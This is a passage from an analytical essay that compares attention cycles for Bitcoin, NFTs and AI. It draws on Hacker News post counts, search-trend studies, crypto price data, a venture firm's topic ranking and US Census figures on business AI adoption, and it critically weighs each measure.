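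He made three testable predictions: that August would bring substantially more than 40 posts, that a bubble would peak before the end of the year, and that the price would pass $5,000 before December. He also guessed that the peak would come in two or three months at perhaps $10,000, though his gut feeling was that even $5,000 was wishful thinking.

Both of Stanley's price predictions came true, though the peak came later than he had guessed and at nearly twice the price. *Techno-hype part 2*, a sceptical blog post from 16 November 2017, valued a hoard of about a million bitcoins at $7.5 billion, or roughly $7,500 each. Comments under the post record a price above $19,500 in mid-December and below $13,000 by the end of the same week. Stanley meant his prediction about August posts to be an early test of the other two, and anyone can check it by repeating his search. But the price could have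 risen for reasons unrelated to Hacker News, so two correct price forecasts are weak evidence that the posts were a signal.

Forecasting a large rise in Bitcoin was also less daring than it sounds. Bitcoin gained an average of 21.6% a month from January 2011 to May 2018 (Liu and Tsyvinski, 2018, *Risks and Returns of Cryptocurrency*). Four independent months at that average would yield an expected gain of about 119%, while Stanley's forecast of $5,000 required a rise of only 85%. This comparison somewhat understates how daring he was, because a few very large monthly gains pull the average up and the period includes the boom he was predicting. Still, he had three earlier cases, all chosen after looking at the chart, and he told readers not to trade on them.

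### How price and attention can feed each other

When Bitcoin's price jumps, people look it up. Some of them post about it, others see the posts and buy, and their buying pushes the price up again. Garcia, Tessone and colleagues (2014), in *The digital traces of bubbles*, tested this account with daily data up to October 2013. They tracked the price, Google searches, the share of tweets that mentioned Bitcoin, and downloads of the Bitcoin software as a stand-in for new users. Their model predicts each day's change in every series from the previous day's changes in all four. For the price, it gives

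$$\Delta P_t = 0.153\,\Delta P_{t-1} + 0.137\,\Delta U_{t-1} + 0.100\,\Delta W_{t-1} - 0.233\,\Delta S_{t-1} + \dots$$

where $P$ is the price, $U$ new users, $W$ tweets and $S$ searches. The researchers put the changes on a common scale, so the coefficients are comparable. Two more links complete the first loop: a price rise of one unit goes with 0.386 more searches the next day, and one unit more searches goes with 0.243 more tweets the day after. A second loop runs from searches to new users (0.158) and from them back to the price.

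Garcia and colleagues conclude that these two loops can produce bubbles without any outside news. Multiplying the coefficients makes that look doubtful, at least from day to day. When the price rises by one unit, the loop through tweets adds 0.386 × 0.243 × 0.100, or about 0.009, and the loop through new users adds about 0.008. The increase in searches also directly lowers the price by 0.386 × 0.233, or about 0.09, which is about ten times what either loop adds. People may search for news before they sell. Three of the four largest one-day falls came the day after one of the eight largest jumps in searches.

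The model is linear and averages quiet days with frantic ones, so it may understate what happens in a mania. The loops appear only in data from late November 2012 onward. Before then, Bitcoin may have had too few users for a rising price to prompt much discussion.

### Whether searches lead the price or follow it

*What Are the Main Drivers of the Bitcoin Price?* compares the price with Google and Wikipedia searches, over cycles of different lengths, to see which moved first. The price led until mid-2012, searches led from January to April 2013, and neither clearly led after that. This agrees well with Stanley's chart, in which the 2011 surge in posts followed a price rise and the March 2013 surge came before the price peak.

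Urquhart, in *What Causes the Attention of Bitcoin?* (2018), used American searches for Bitcoin from August 2010 to July 2017 and found that they mostly followed the market. The estimates imply about 5% more searches the day after trading volume doubles and about 3% more two days after a 10% price gain. These effects hold only from late October 2013, just before the price first reached $1,000.

Urquhart concludes that searches do not help to predict volatility, volume or returns. In the full sample, however, searches four and five days earlier have a small positive link with returns, and one test of whether searches predict returns is significant at the 5% level. Both results disappear in the data after October 2013.

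Liu and Tsyvinski reached the opposite conclusion. When searches for "Bitcoin" were one standard deviation higher, the return two weeks ahead was 2.3 percentage points higher. When tweets were one standard deviation higher, the return one week ahead was 2.5 points higher. Bitcoin gained an average of 11.2% in the week following those with the most searches (the top fifth), compared with 1.07% following those with the fewest. When searches for "Bitcoin hack" rose relative to searches for "Bitcoin", the next week's return was lower. In the version published in *The Review of Financial Studies*, Liu and Tsyvinski (2021) still say that attention strongly forecasts returns.

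An effect of 2.3 points is large for a stock but small for Bitcoin, whose weekly returns had a standard deviation of 16.6%. The disagreement with Urquhart probably comes partly from the time scale, since one study looks days ahead and the other weeks ahead. The periods also differ, as Urquhart's data stop in July 2017, just before the biggest boom of the decade, while Liu and Tsyvinski's run to May 2018. A few weeks in late 2017, when searches and the price both soared, could account for much of their result.

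Studies that allow for influence in both directions tend to find it. *The causal relationship between Bitcoin attention and Bitcoin returns* (Dastgir, Demir and colleagues, 2019) found it for 2013 to 2017. *The link between Bitcoin and Google Trends attention* (Aslanidis, Bariviera and López, 2021) measured how much the recent past of one series improves a forecast of another, compared with using only the second series' own past. Between 2015 and 2021, searches and returns each helped forecast the other for up to six days, by similar amounts. Volatility provided about twice as much information about later searches as searches did about later volatility. The study found no link before mid-2016, and Bitcoin's price rose from $800 to $20,000 the next year.

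The number of tweets about Bitcoin seems to drive the next day's trading volume and volatility (Shen, Urquhart and Wang, 2019, *Does Twitter predict Bitcoin?*). *Social media and bitcoin metrics* compares daily changes in searches with daily changes on the Bitcoin network in 2017 and 2018. The correlation was 0.54 with the volume of transactions and −0.04, close to zero, with the price. So on any given day people looked Bitcoin up because there was a lot of activity, whether the price was rising or falling.

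Across these studies, attention to Bitcoin reliably rises after large price moves and heavy trading. It sometimes also rises before the price does, but that link is weaker and appears only in some periods.

### Use followed the price as well

Attention to Bitcoin does not seem to have followed use. The evidence suggests that price rises brought in users, rather than people taking up Bitcoin for their own purposes and pushing up the price. Auer and colleagues found that users of crypto exchange apps arrived about two months after price rises. A 1% higher price went with about 1.1% more daily users, or 0.9% after they allowed for stock markets, gold, inflation and economic uncertainty. When China's crackdown on mining cut the price by 39%, the inflow of new users in other countries fell by 30%. The unrest in Kazakhstan cut the price by 19% and the inflow by 15%.

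New users also moved the price. In a model covering 57 countries, a 12-point jump in users raised the price by 6 points at once, but the effect was gone after two months. A 15-point jump in the price raised the number of users by only 3 points at first, but it kept bringing in more users for seven months.

Auer and colleagues found that 73% of cryptocurrency app users had first downloaded an app when Bitcoin cost more than $20,000, which was above its price in October 2022. In a simulation where each user invested $100 a month starting in the month of download, 81% lost money, and the median user lost $431 of $900. The largest holders were selling while small buyers came in.

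These losses were measured near the bottom of the market. Bitcoin's price later passed $120,000, so anyone who bought in 2021 and held would have made a profit by 2025. Many may not have held, given how quickly new users stopped arriving when the price fell.

Founders of startups reacted more slowly than app users. *The Startup Zeitgeist* (Friedman, 2016) reports the share of applicants to Y Combinator, the investor that runs Hacker News, who mentioned various terms. Mentions of Bitcoin had fallen 61% in a year, while "blockchain" was rising and seemed about to overtake it. Many founders had apparently lost interest in the coin but not in the technology behind it. Bitcoin's price had bottomed out at around $200 in early 2015 and was already recovering, so founders' attention to Bitcoin was still falling while its price rose.

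### NFTs after the peak

NFTs have surged only once so far, so they are the better example for people who expect a craze to end. The tracking site NonFungible counted the most sales in September 2021, about 225,000 a day, and the most active wallets in November, about 119,000. Google searches for "NFT" peaked in January 2022, when the number of sales had already fallen sharply. By early May 2022 NonFungible counted about 19,000 sales a day and 14,000 active wallets, and searches had fallen by roughly 80%, as The Wall Street Journal reported at the time.

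NFT trading also peaked in January 2022. The crypto data company Dune put that month's trading at about $17 billion and September's at $466 million, a fall of 97%. But some of the January total was wash trading, in which someone sells an item to another account they control to make the price look high and the market look busy. Blockchains make this easy because anyone can open many accounts without giving a name.

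Estimates of wash trading look very inconsistent. *NFT Wash Trading* (2022) treats sales on the Ethereum blockchain as a network of accounts and searches it for suspicious patterns, such as an item returning to an account that has already sold it. It classes at least 2.04% of sales as suspicious. *Beyond the Surface* (2023) cites a Dune report that wash trading made up as much as 80% of trading volume at its height in January 2022.

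The first figure is a share of sales and the second a share of money, so both can be right. Suppose a market has 100 sales. In 98 of them a real buyer pays $100, and in the other two a trader sells to himself for $20,000 each time. The fake sales are 2% of the total, but they account for $40,000 of the $49,800 that changed hands, or about 80%. Traders had a reason to do this in January 2022, because a new marketplace was paying rewards in proportion to the value people traded. The 2.04% is a lower bound, since the search catches only patterns that closely match the usual definition.

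If 80% of January's trading volume was fake and none of September's was, real trading still collapsed, from about $3.4 billion to $466 million, a fall of 86% instead of 97%. Measuring enthusiasm for NFTs by trading volume alone therefore overstates both its peak and its fall.

A small NFT market survives. Sales in the week to 17 November 2026 came to $35.11 million, according to EconoTimes' *NFT Sales Rise to $35.11 Million as Transactions Decline* (2026), which uses counts by the tracking site CryptoSlam. That is about $150 million a month, less than 1% of the published January 2022 figure, or between 4% and 5% if suspected wash trades are excluded from that figure. These percentages are rough because CryptoSlam and Dune count differently. The average sale was worth about $57. The best-selling collection was Courtyard, whose tokens give buyers a claim on physical collectibles rather than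 pictures. The company keeps the collectibles, such as trading cards, in a vault.

The number of NFT buyers in 2026 is too erratic to show much. EconoTimes' *Weekly NFT Sales Reach $42.13 Million; Ethereum Ranks First* (2026), from 31 October, reported 216,012 buyers, and its *Ethereum Leads $34.95 Million Weekly NFT Sales Snapshot for Nov. 10* (2026) reported 20,610. A week later there were 86,041. Sales in dollars changed by less than a fifth over those weeks. The figures count accounts, and one person or program can run thousands of them.

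*32 NFT predictions that aged like milk* (Tomlin, 2026) reviews promoters' predictions about NFTs. With few exceptions, even the leading collections have fallen sharply in value, or their makers have backed away from promises or abandoned the collections.

### What is left of crypto in 2026

Bitcoin has crashed several times, and so far it has always come back to a higher peak.

| Peak | Price at the peak | Low that followed | Fall |
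|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | about $1,100 | about $200 (early 2015) | 82% |
| December 2017 | over $19,500 | about $3,200 (December 2018) | 84% |
| November 2021 | $69,000 | about $15,500 (November 2022) | 78% |
| October 2025 | about $126,200 | $41,400 so far (December 2026) | 67% |

Each peak was a smaller multiple of the one before, at about 18 times, then 3.5, then 1.8. Crypto apps had about 119,000 daily users in August 2015 and more than 32.5 million at the 2021 peak. A third of the Bitcoin posts that Stanley found from June 2011 wrongly predicted its death. The craze had died down by early 2015 but returned about two years later.

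On 2 December 2026 one bitcoin cost $59,818, down from $91,288 a year earlier, according to Hostetler (2026), in *Current price of Bitcoin for Dec. 2, 2026*. That was 53% below the record, and investors had withdrawn $6.2 billion from funds that hold Bitcoin, according to Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin's Four-Year Cycle*. In the same week the US National Security Agency urged a faster switch to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers, and remarks on social media by the head of the internet company Cloudflare and the investor Martin Shkreli added to fears about the security of Bitcoin wallets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), reports that Bitcoin fell as low as $41,400 on these fears. It recovered to $44,600 after Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet,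 but said there was no immediate threat to the public.

No public evidence shows that AI has broken Bitcoin's own cryptography. But many traders had borrowed to bet on a rise, and within 24 hours exchanges closed out $4.48 billion of crypto positions, of which $3.66 billion were bets that prices would go up. These forced sales push the price down further, so the feedback between price and buyers runs in reverse. At $44,600, the roughly 20 million bitcoins in existence are still worth about $0.9 trillion. By most standards that makes Bitcoin a lasting investment, although it never became the everyday money its inventor described.

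Stablecoins are the part of crypto with the clearest practical use. They are tied to an ordinary currency, so people generally don't buy them hoping the price will rise. People use them to move dollars across borders, to save in dollars where the local currency is weak, and to hold money between trades in other coins. The total in circulation passed $300 billion in late 2025. On 2 December 2026, with Bitcoin down 23% in a month, the largest stablecoin, Tether, traded at $0.99. Because stablecoins are also used for trading, their growth still depends partly on Bitcoin's price.

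The number of cryptocurrency developers has fallen less sharply than the number of NFT buyers. The investment firm Electric Capital, which tracks contributors to public crypto code, counted about 23,600 monthly active developers in November 2024, 7% fewer than a year earlier. The count had been higher in 2022, but it fell much less than the price of most tokens. It excludes people who work only on private code, and it is a poor measure of how many people use what the developers build.

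### AI has share prices, but chatbots do not

Some of this feedback between prices and attention could now reach AI. Anthropic listed its shares in the autumn of 2026, and by 21 November they were falling at the same time as Bitcoin (Daodu, 2026, *Anthropic and Bitcoin Are Both Falling*). When a public company's share price jumps, it gets headlines, and some readers buy the shares. Searches for "Anthropic" may therefore come from investors checking the price as well as from people who want to use Claude. If AI shares keep falling, some of the attention to AI could fall with them, while some could rise for a time because people also look things up when they are worried.

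The link between price and users is much harder to apply to large language models, because nobody uses a chatbot to resell it. A 39% fall in Bitcoin's price kept away almost a third of new users, but the same fall in Anthropic's share price would not immediately change how Claude works or what a subscription costs.

Share prices could still affect users indirectly, because AI companies need investors' money to sell some services below cost. If falling shares made that money scarce, companies might raise prices or cut free use, and some casual users would leave. This would take months and would appear first in companies' prices, whereas fewer new users joined crypto within days of a price fall.

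## AI's share of attention since 2016 and how far the counts can be trusted

Searches for NFTs fell by roughly 80% within about four months of their peak, but attention to AI on Hacker News was still growing in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT came out. The site mahl.me measured the share of new submissions about AI in the same two weeks of May in different years. The last column of the table gives each share as the number of AI posts for every 100 posts about anything else.

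| May of | AI's share of new posts | AI posts per 100 other posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.3% | 3 |
| 2018 | 5.8% | 6 |
| 2022 | 3.5% | 4 |
| 2023 | 15.2% | 18 |
| 2025 | 19% | 23 |
| 2026 | 24.8% | 33 |

Two weeks contain more than 11,000 posts, so chance can change a share by only a few tenths of a percentage point, though news can change it more. Google usually holds its developer conference in May and announces AI products there, so these shares may be somewhat high for the year as a whole.

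The rise in AI's share to 2018 was mostly about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical settings. By May 2022 AI's share had dropped by 40%, almost to its 2016 level, but this was a poor guide to deep learning's future, since LLMs are deep neural networks. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all LLMs, in 2017, and laboratories trained larger and larger versions while attention to AI fell.

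Castillo (2026), in *LLM research on Hacker News is drying up*, found the same wave in the share of Hacker News stories that link to arXiv, a free online archive of research papers. The share peaked around 2019, and 41 of the 100 papers with the most votes that year were about deep learning. The quiet period that followed lasted until just before the boom. In *How much of Hacker News is AI?*, a monthly count by the Hacker News user beekthos (2026), the lowest month of the past five years was January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. This earlier wave is only one case, but it is a closer comparison for large language models than NFTs are, because it concerns an earlier stage of the same technology.

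### What the AI posts displaced

About 28 of 809 new posts a day were about AI in May 2022, and 233 of 940 in May 2026. The number of other posts was therefore

$$809 - 28 = 781 \quad\text{in 2022}, \qquad 940 - 233 = 707 \quad\text{in 2026}.$$

AI gained 205 posts a day while the site as a whole gained 131, so posts on other subjects fell by 74 a day. That was a 9% fall in number, but their share of the site fell by 22%, from 96.5% to 75.2%. A programming language that kept the same share of non-AI posts would therefore have lost more than a fifth of its share of all posts. This effect is too small to account for most of the 60% fall in MongoDB headlines.

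The mix of posts on subjects other than AI has also changed. Hacker News has a category called "Show HN", where people present things they have made. According to beekthos, it grew from 805 posts a month in late 2022 to 4,199 in 2026, and about 24% of them were about AI throughout. Show HN posts on other subjects therefore rose from about 20 a day to about 105. Subtracting these from the mahl.me figures leaves ordinary posts on other subjects, which fell from roughly 760 a day to 600. That is a drop of a fifth, compared with a tenth when Show HN posts are included. This estimate is rough because it combines two counts made with different methods.

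AI coding tools probably account for part of the growth in Show HN, since they let one person build in a weekend what used to take months. A post about a recipe app built with Claude may not mention AI in its title, and would then not be counted as a post about AI.

### Why the share has to stop growing

From 2022 to 2026, AI's share of new posts grew by an average of 63% a year. At that rate it would reach 40% in 2027, 66% in 2028 and more than 100% in 2029. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, the growth must slow even if people become steadily more interested.

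Suppose the number of AI posts doubles every year from now on and the number of other posts stays the same. For every 100 other posts, there would be 33 AI posts now and 67, 133, 267 and 533 in the next four years. AI's share of all posts would rise from 25% to 40%, 57%, 73% and 84%. In the last year the share would grow by only 11 points even though the number of AI posts had doubled again, so someone who saw only the share might conclude that enthusiasm was running out.

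The share can also level off long before it nears 100%. In beekthos's narrowest count, which looks only for the word "AI", the share peaked at 15.9% in February 2026. No month had beaten that by August, and the average for the year so far was 14.4%. These shares are too far below 100% for that limit to explain the pause. AI may have taken about as much of the site as its readers will tolerate, or February may have been an unusually busy month, but six months of data are too few to tell.

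Investment can keep rising after attention peaks. *Regularity in Cryptocurrency Market Cycles* (2026) finds that Google searches for Bitcoin peaked 172 days before the market's high of November 2021, and views of Bitcoin's Wikipedia page peaked 273 days before it. The search figure comes from a single download of Google Trends, so the exact date is uncertain.

### The stories that reach the top, and their tone

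Gizmodo reported a count of top-ten stories, which reflects readers' votes as well as what people post. Zach Perkel, who works for the AI company Fractal, made the count from 24,910 stories between January 2019 and mid-August 2025. AI accounted for 39 of them in the first quarter of 2019, 89 in the last quarter of 2022 and 174 in the first quarter of 2023. From July to mid-August 2025 there were 337, about 17 times the early 2019 rate.

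That last figure is hard to believe as it stands. The whole sample averages about ten stories a day, so half a quarter should contain around 470, and 337 would be 71% of them. Those weeks were busy because OpenAI released GPT-5, but other counts of the front page are much lower. The blogger lcamtuf (2026), in *How much of HN is AI?*, checked the top five stories for each day of February 2026 and found only three days without LLM news. If AI stories were scattered at random, that would imply they made up about 36% of the top five. lcamtuf also counted generously, including a story he regarded as disguised marketing for an AI company.

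The method may explain some of the gap. According to a short summary in FAUN.dev's *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?*, Perkel used OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini model to sort the stories. A model may count a story as being about AI when it only touches on the subject. The stories may also be spread unevenly over the years. The rise is too large to be only an artifact of the method, but the 2025 level is doubtful.

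FAUN.dev also says that interest took off after GPT-4 and not after ChatGPT, but the dates don't fit this well. The number of top-ten stories nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2023, and GPT-4 came out on 14 March, about two weeks before the quarter ended. In beekthos's count of new posts, the share had already passed 5% in February.

The stories have become more negative. Perkel's model classed 27% of the AI stories as negative in the first quarter of 2025, 36% in the second and 42% in the unfinished third. Automatic labels of this kind are often wrong. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI projects on Hacker News, tested an earlier OpenAI model against labels that two people had agreed on. The model scored 0.76, where 1 is perfect. The two people had also disagreed on some labels before discussing them.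 The 42% could therefore easily be off by several points, but wrong labels are less likely to explain a 15-point rise measured with one method.

Negative stories still count as attention, and they did not replace the others. If 42% of the 337 stories were negative, about 195 were not, and those 195 stories from half a quarter outnumber all the AI stories in the first full quarter after ChatGPT's release. Readers became more critical of AI while reading more about it. Similarly, developers came to trust AI tools less while using them more.

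### Research papers

Castillo thinks interest in LLM research is fading. By April 2026 the share of Hacker News stories linking to arXiv had been falling fast for several months. His chart covers papers on every subject, not just LLMs, so it doesn't fully support his title. He also reports that 59% of the 100 most popular papers of 2023 to 2026 were about LLMs or AI. Readers may be tired of papers, or research news may be appearing elsewhere, since the leading laboratories now announce much of their work on their own websites. The total number of AI posts was rising over the same period.

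Votes for papers are also a poor guide to which ones will matter. Castillo asked Claude to guess which recent papers would hold up, and the list included the two preprints about LK-99, a supposed room-temperature superconductor. They had 2,408 and 1,690 votes, far more than any other paper he lists. Other laboratories could not reproduce the effect. (Claude included them as a landmark in how scientists check one another's claims, which is a kinder reading.)

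Researchers seem to move between subjects very quickly. In *Paper Espresso*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 13,388 papers that users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had recommended over 35 months. An LLM gave each paper two or three topic labels and merged similar labels, and the researchers computed each topic's share of the labels in each month. For topics with at least 15 papers and four active months, the median time was eight months from first appearance to peak share and one month from the peak to half of it.

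A fall that fast is partly an artefact of small numbers. If a topic typically attracts two papers a month, but happens to get five one month and two the next, its share more than halves even though researchers are just as interested as before. The highest month of any short, noisy series is likely to be high partly by chance, so what follows will look like a collapse. The monthly merging can add to this, because the same work may be counted under "multimodal LLMs" one month and "vision-language models" the next. Instruction tuning, which teaches models to follow requests, took seven months to halve, and methods for running models efficiently took four.

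Du and colleagues also use statistical rules to sort topics into Gartner's phases. LLMs are classed as being in the trough of disillusionment only because their share has fallen. The number of papers about them has kept growing along with the site, which took in 259 papers in May 2023 and 923 in October 2025.

### One topic or several in turn

In mid-2025 reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, became the most common topic in these papers. Most of the interest was in using it to make LLMs reason better, and its papers also carried the label "large language models" more often than any other label. LLMs therefore lost ground to reinforcement learning in a count by topic, but the shift did not change the count for AI as a whole.

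Attention also moves between AI products. Andrade, in *I Analyzed 4.78M HN Items to Create an Interactive 2025 Infographic*, found that mentions of the Chinese company DeepSeek rose sharply in January 2025 and had dropped by 92% by March. Claude overtook ChatGPT in mentions during the second half of the year. Mentions of DeepSeek fell faster and further than searches for NFTs did. But AI's share of posts on Hacker News grew from 8% to 13% over the year, because people who stopped posting about DeepSeek posted about other models.

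The programmer Glyph thinks AI has always gone through the same cycle. As Willison summarises it in *A Grand Unified Theory of the AI Hype Cycle*, someone invents a technique, outsiders promote it as the way to true AI, and it turns out not to be. Meanwhile, specialists use the technique and play down the word "AI", until a new technique takes over the label. Deep learning fits this pattern reasonably well, although interest in it never really faded.

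The subjects that newspapers cover as AI have also changed. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) measured the share of *New York Times* articles that discussed AI over 30 years. The share fell from 1987, when funding and confidence in the field collapsed, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. In 1986 an article about AI might be about controlling space weapons, in 1997 about chess, in 2006 about a search engine and in 2016 about a driverless car. Coverage of AI as a whole recovered, but coverage of some of its main subjects from the 1980s did not.

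This makes "AI" a bad match for "NFT". An NFT is one product, while AI is a family of techniques with new members every year. Five successive two-year crazes under one name would keep attention on that name for ten years. DeepSeek or AI image generators would be a fairer match for NFTs, while AI is a better match for crypto as a whole, which has also gone through several crazes, from Bitcoin to token sales to NFTs. By that comparison, the lasting attention to AI is less unusual, although attention to crypto fell much further between surges.

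The topics people discuss may reveal more than the number of posts. *Anatomy of a Digital Bubble* (2025) studied Reddit posts about Decentraland, a virtual world where people bought land as NFTs. At the end of 2021 there were ten times as many posts as a year earlier, and talk about investing overtook talk about the world's features. *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (2026) studied the community around Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. People there discussed how to set up coding agents, why they crash and what they cost to run, which are questions about a tool in use. But a forum for users of an editor was likely to attract such questions, and investors in AI discuss it elsewhere.

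### Why the counts disagree

Andrade's figure for AI's share in 2025 is 13% and mahl.me's is 19%. The gap is wider than it looks, because AI's share in Andrade's count started the year at 8% and ended it at 13%, so the average was probably between 10% and 11%. This average is close to beekthos's figure for the word "AI" alone.

| Count | Period | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mahl.me | two weeks in May | 19% | 24.8% |
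| beekthos, "AI" only | whole year (2026 to August) | 10.9% | 14.4% |
| beekthos, wider word list | whole year (2026 to August) | 16.1% | 21.9% |
| Andrade | start to end of year | 8% to 13% | |

Much of the difference between the counts comes from the choice of words. beekthos's narrow count accepts "AI" and "AI-powered" but not "OpenAI". Adding LLM, GPT and the names of models and companies raises the share by about half. The narrow count, the broader one and mahl.me's all show growth of about a third from 2025 to 2026, so the counts are much more reliable for the recent trend than for the size of AI's share.

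The counts diverge over longer periods. On the narrow count, AI first passed 1% in October 2016, but mahl.me already had it at 3.3% that May. Titles at that time often contained "deep learning" or "machine learning" but not "AI", so a word list that suits one period misses part of the attention in another. Since 2016, AI's share has grown more than 14-fold on the narrow count and between seven- and eightfold on mahl.me's.

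Adding search terms brings in false matches. Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues left out "palm" and "transformer", which are both AI terms and ordinary words, and they describe their count as a minimum. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) tried to track "attention", the name of a technique inside LLMs, on Google Trends, but ordinary uses of the word swamped the technical ones. Searching the full text of posts also brings in false matches. The study of Visual Studio Code picked up threads about terminals and cursors because somebody had mentioned AI in a comment. Counting only titles avoids this, but it misses a post about AI whose title says only that a company has rewritten its software in eleven days.

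AI's share also depends on the total number of posts counted. The writing consultancy Pith & Pip found 384,871 Hacker News posts in the year to November 2025, or about 1,050 a day, whereas mahl.me counted 842 a day in May 2025. Removed posts are a likely reason for the difference, because software and users flag many submissions as spam or as breaking the rules, and researchers can include or exclude these. The 19% share that mahl.me found for AI is about 160 posts a day, which would be 15% of 1,050. The gap between the two shares would be smaller if the extra posts include a lot of AI spam, but nobody seems to have checked.

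AI's share is higher in counts of the front page than in counts of new posts, because voters favour AI stories. beekthos noticed the difference but had not yet looked into why. The front page also has only 30 places, which makes the crowding worse, and a few hundred early voters can decide what everyone else sees.

Finally, posts now take less effort to write. lcamtuf ran the February stories through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and concluded that AI had written some of them, though people in the discussion of beekthos's count disagreed about whether such detectors work. Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues found that the developers of AI projects had posted at least 19% of the stories about those projects. NoSQL companies also promoted themselves on the site, but in 2010 a person had to write each post. The number of submissions is therefore a weaker sign of human interest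 now than it was then, and may overstate AI's share in particular.

### Sequoia's ranking

In the summer of 2026, Konstantine Buhler, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, and Oliver Cho, an intern, ranked the topics Hacker News discussed most in each year since 2007. State of AI's *Sequoia Spent the Summer Measuring 20 Years of Hype* (2026) reports that crypto entered the list in 2011 and peaked in 2017. LLMs entered the top 15 in 2016 and reached first place in 2022. AI coding entered at number 12 in 2021 and was first in 2026.

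One of Buhler's conclusions is that chasing hype rarely works, because the most valuable companies hardly ever came from the year's top topic. Airbnb was founded in 2008, when the site mostly discussed Google, and Anthropic in 2021, when the site mostly discussed crypto. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a company choosing at random among 15 or more topics would seldom pick the top one. Anthropic also works on LLMs, which first made the list five years before the company was founded.

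Buhler also says that lasting attention is usually a sign of something real. His example is the group of topics around Elon Musk's companies, which has been in the top 15 for 14 straight years. State of AI suggests this is because companies that build and ship things keep giving people something to argue about. The idea is sensible, but the ranking can't establish it, because how long a topic stays on the list depends on how broadly it is defined. Tesla and SpaceX together will stay on the list longer than either would alone, and "AI" will stay longer than "chatbots".

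Crypto is a difficult case for Buhler's test. Attention to it lasted at least from 2011 to 2021, which by that test marks something real, and Bitcoin has lasted as an investment. But Bitcoin did not become everyday money, and NFTs collapsed even though they belonged to a topic that had been on the list for a decade. So crypto passes if "real" means only that something survives, which is an easy standard to meet, but fails if it means that the promises come true.

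Hindsight makes the early appearances less reliable. Hardly anyone used the phrase "large language model" in 2016, and *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* finds searches for it rising only from late 2021. Whoever assigned posts from 2016 to that topic presumably knew how important it would become. State of AI also points out survivorship bias. Over the years, plenty of topics ranked 12th and never became prominent, and readers notice AI coding at number 12 in 2021 only because it is first now. A fair test would take every topic that ever entered near the bottom and count how many climbed. If five in 100 did, an early appearance would mean very little.

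A rank also doesn't show how large a topic's share is. LLMs ranked first in 2022, although ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year and AI of every kind made up 3.5% of new posts in May. First place in 2026 almost certainly means a much larger share than it did in 2022, but Sequoia's chart gives both the same position.

### Newspapers and company reports

Programmers have particular reasons to care about LLMs, so it helps to look at other records too. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles for ones containing both a term for AI and a word such as "risk", "threat" or "fear". The share of articles that did rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, increasing especially sharply after 2022. Shen left out the abbreviation "LLM" because it also stands for a law degree.

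The 7.7% share covers only articles that mention both AI and "risk", so the share for all AI articles must be higher. Because "risk" is a common word in business journalism, the figure is probably closer to a count of all AI news than a count of worries about AI. When Shen sorted the articles into 18 themes and read the top 20 in each, four themes had fewer than five articles that actually discussed harm from AI.

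Companies were slower to react. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that 2.8% of the company annual reports it examined mentioned AI as a risk in 2020. The share rose from 4.8% to 9.8% in 2023, mostly in reports covering 2022, then tripled to 30.4% in 2024 and reached 41.2% (643 of 1,561 reports) in 2025. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, although AI's effect is not yet clear in figures for the whole economy.

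First mentions of blockchain in American companies' filings rose and fell with the price of bitcoin. Mentions of AI risk have gone up every year since 2022, and partial figures for 2026 suggest they are still rising. But once a company's lawyers have added a risk to its annual report, they have little reason to take it out, so the share of reports that mention AI risk would probably stay high for years after executives had lost interest.

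In 2025, 45.2% of the reports also mentioned the company adopting AI. A company can write that whether it has built its whole business around an LLM or bought a few chatbot subscriptions.

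## Use, spending and revenue behind the attention to language models

Since September 2023 the US Census Bureau has asked businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks, in a survey sent to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. At the start 3.7% said yes, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*.

The Bureau has since changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about AI in "any of its business functions", so a firm that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could say yes. In October 2026, because of an executive order, it began asking about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The figures from November 2025 onward come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that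 republishes the Bureau's data.

| When | What the question asked about | Firms saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Mid-2024 | the same | 4.8% |
| Late 2025 | the same | about 10% |
| 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| 4 October 2026 | the same | 24.6% |
| 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

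Dividing the last figure by the one for mid-2024 suggests that use grew more than fivefold. Much of that growth comes from the broader question of November 2025. Counting only the growth under each of the first two wordings gives

$$\frac{10}{4.8} \times \frac{24.6}{17.3} \approx 2.1 \times 1.4 \approx 3.$$

The share of firms using AI has roughly tripled, assuming it would have grown at about the same pace under either survey wording. The "Super Intelligence" wording seems to have made little difference, since the share was 24.2% in the first survey to use it and 25.0% in the second.

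*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, finds that the broader question raised the reported share by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. Presumably many manufacturers use AI in the office but not on the production line.

This series has already misled people twice. In August 2024, The Economist cited a small dip in it. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use by firms with at least 250 employees fell from about 14% to 12%. Willison redrew the chart with newer data. Under the broader question, about 30% of these firms used AI by February 2026, and 40.7% did by October. The broader question explains at least part of the rise from 12% to 30%, but it can't explain the rise from 30% to 40.7%.

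### Firms, workers and hours

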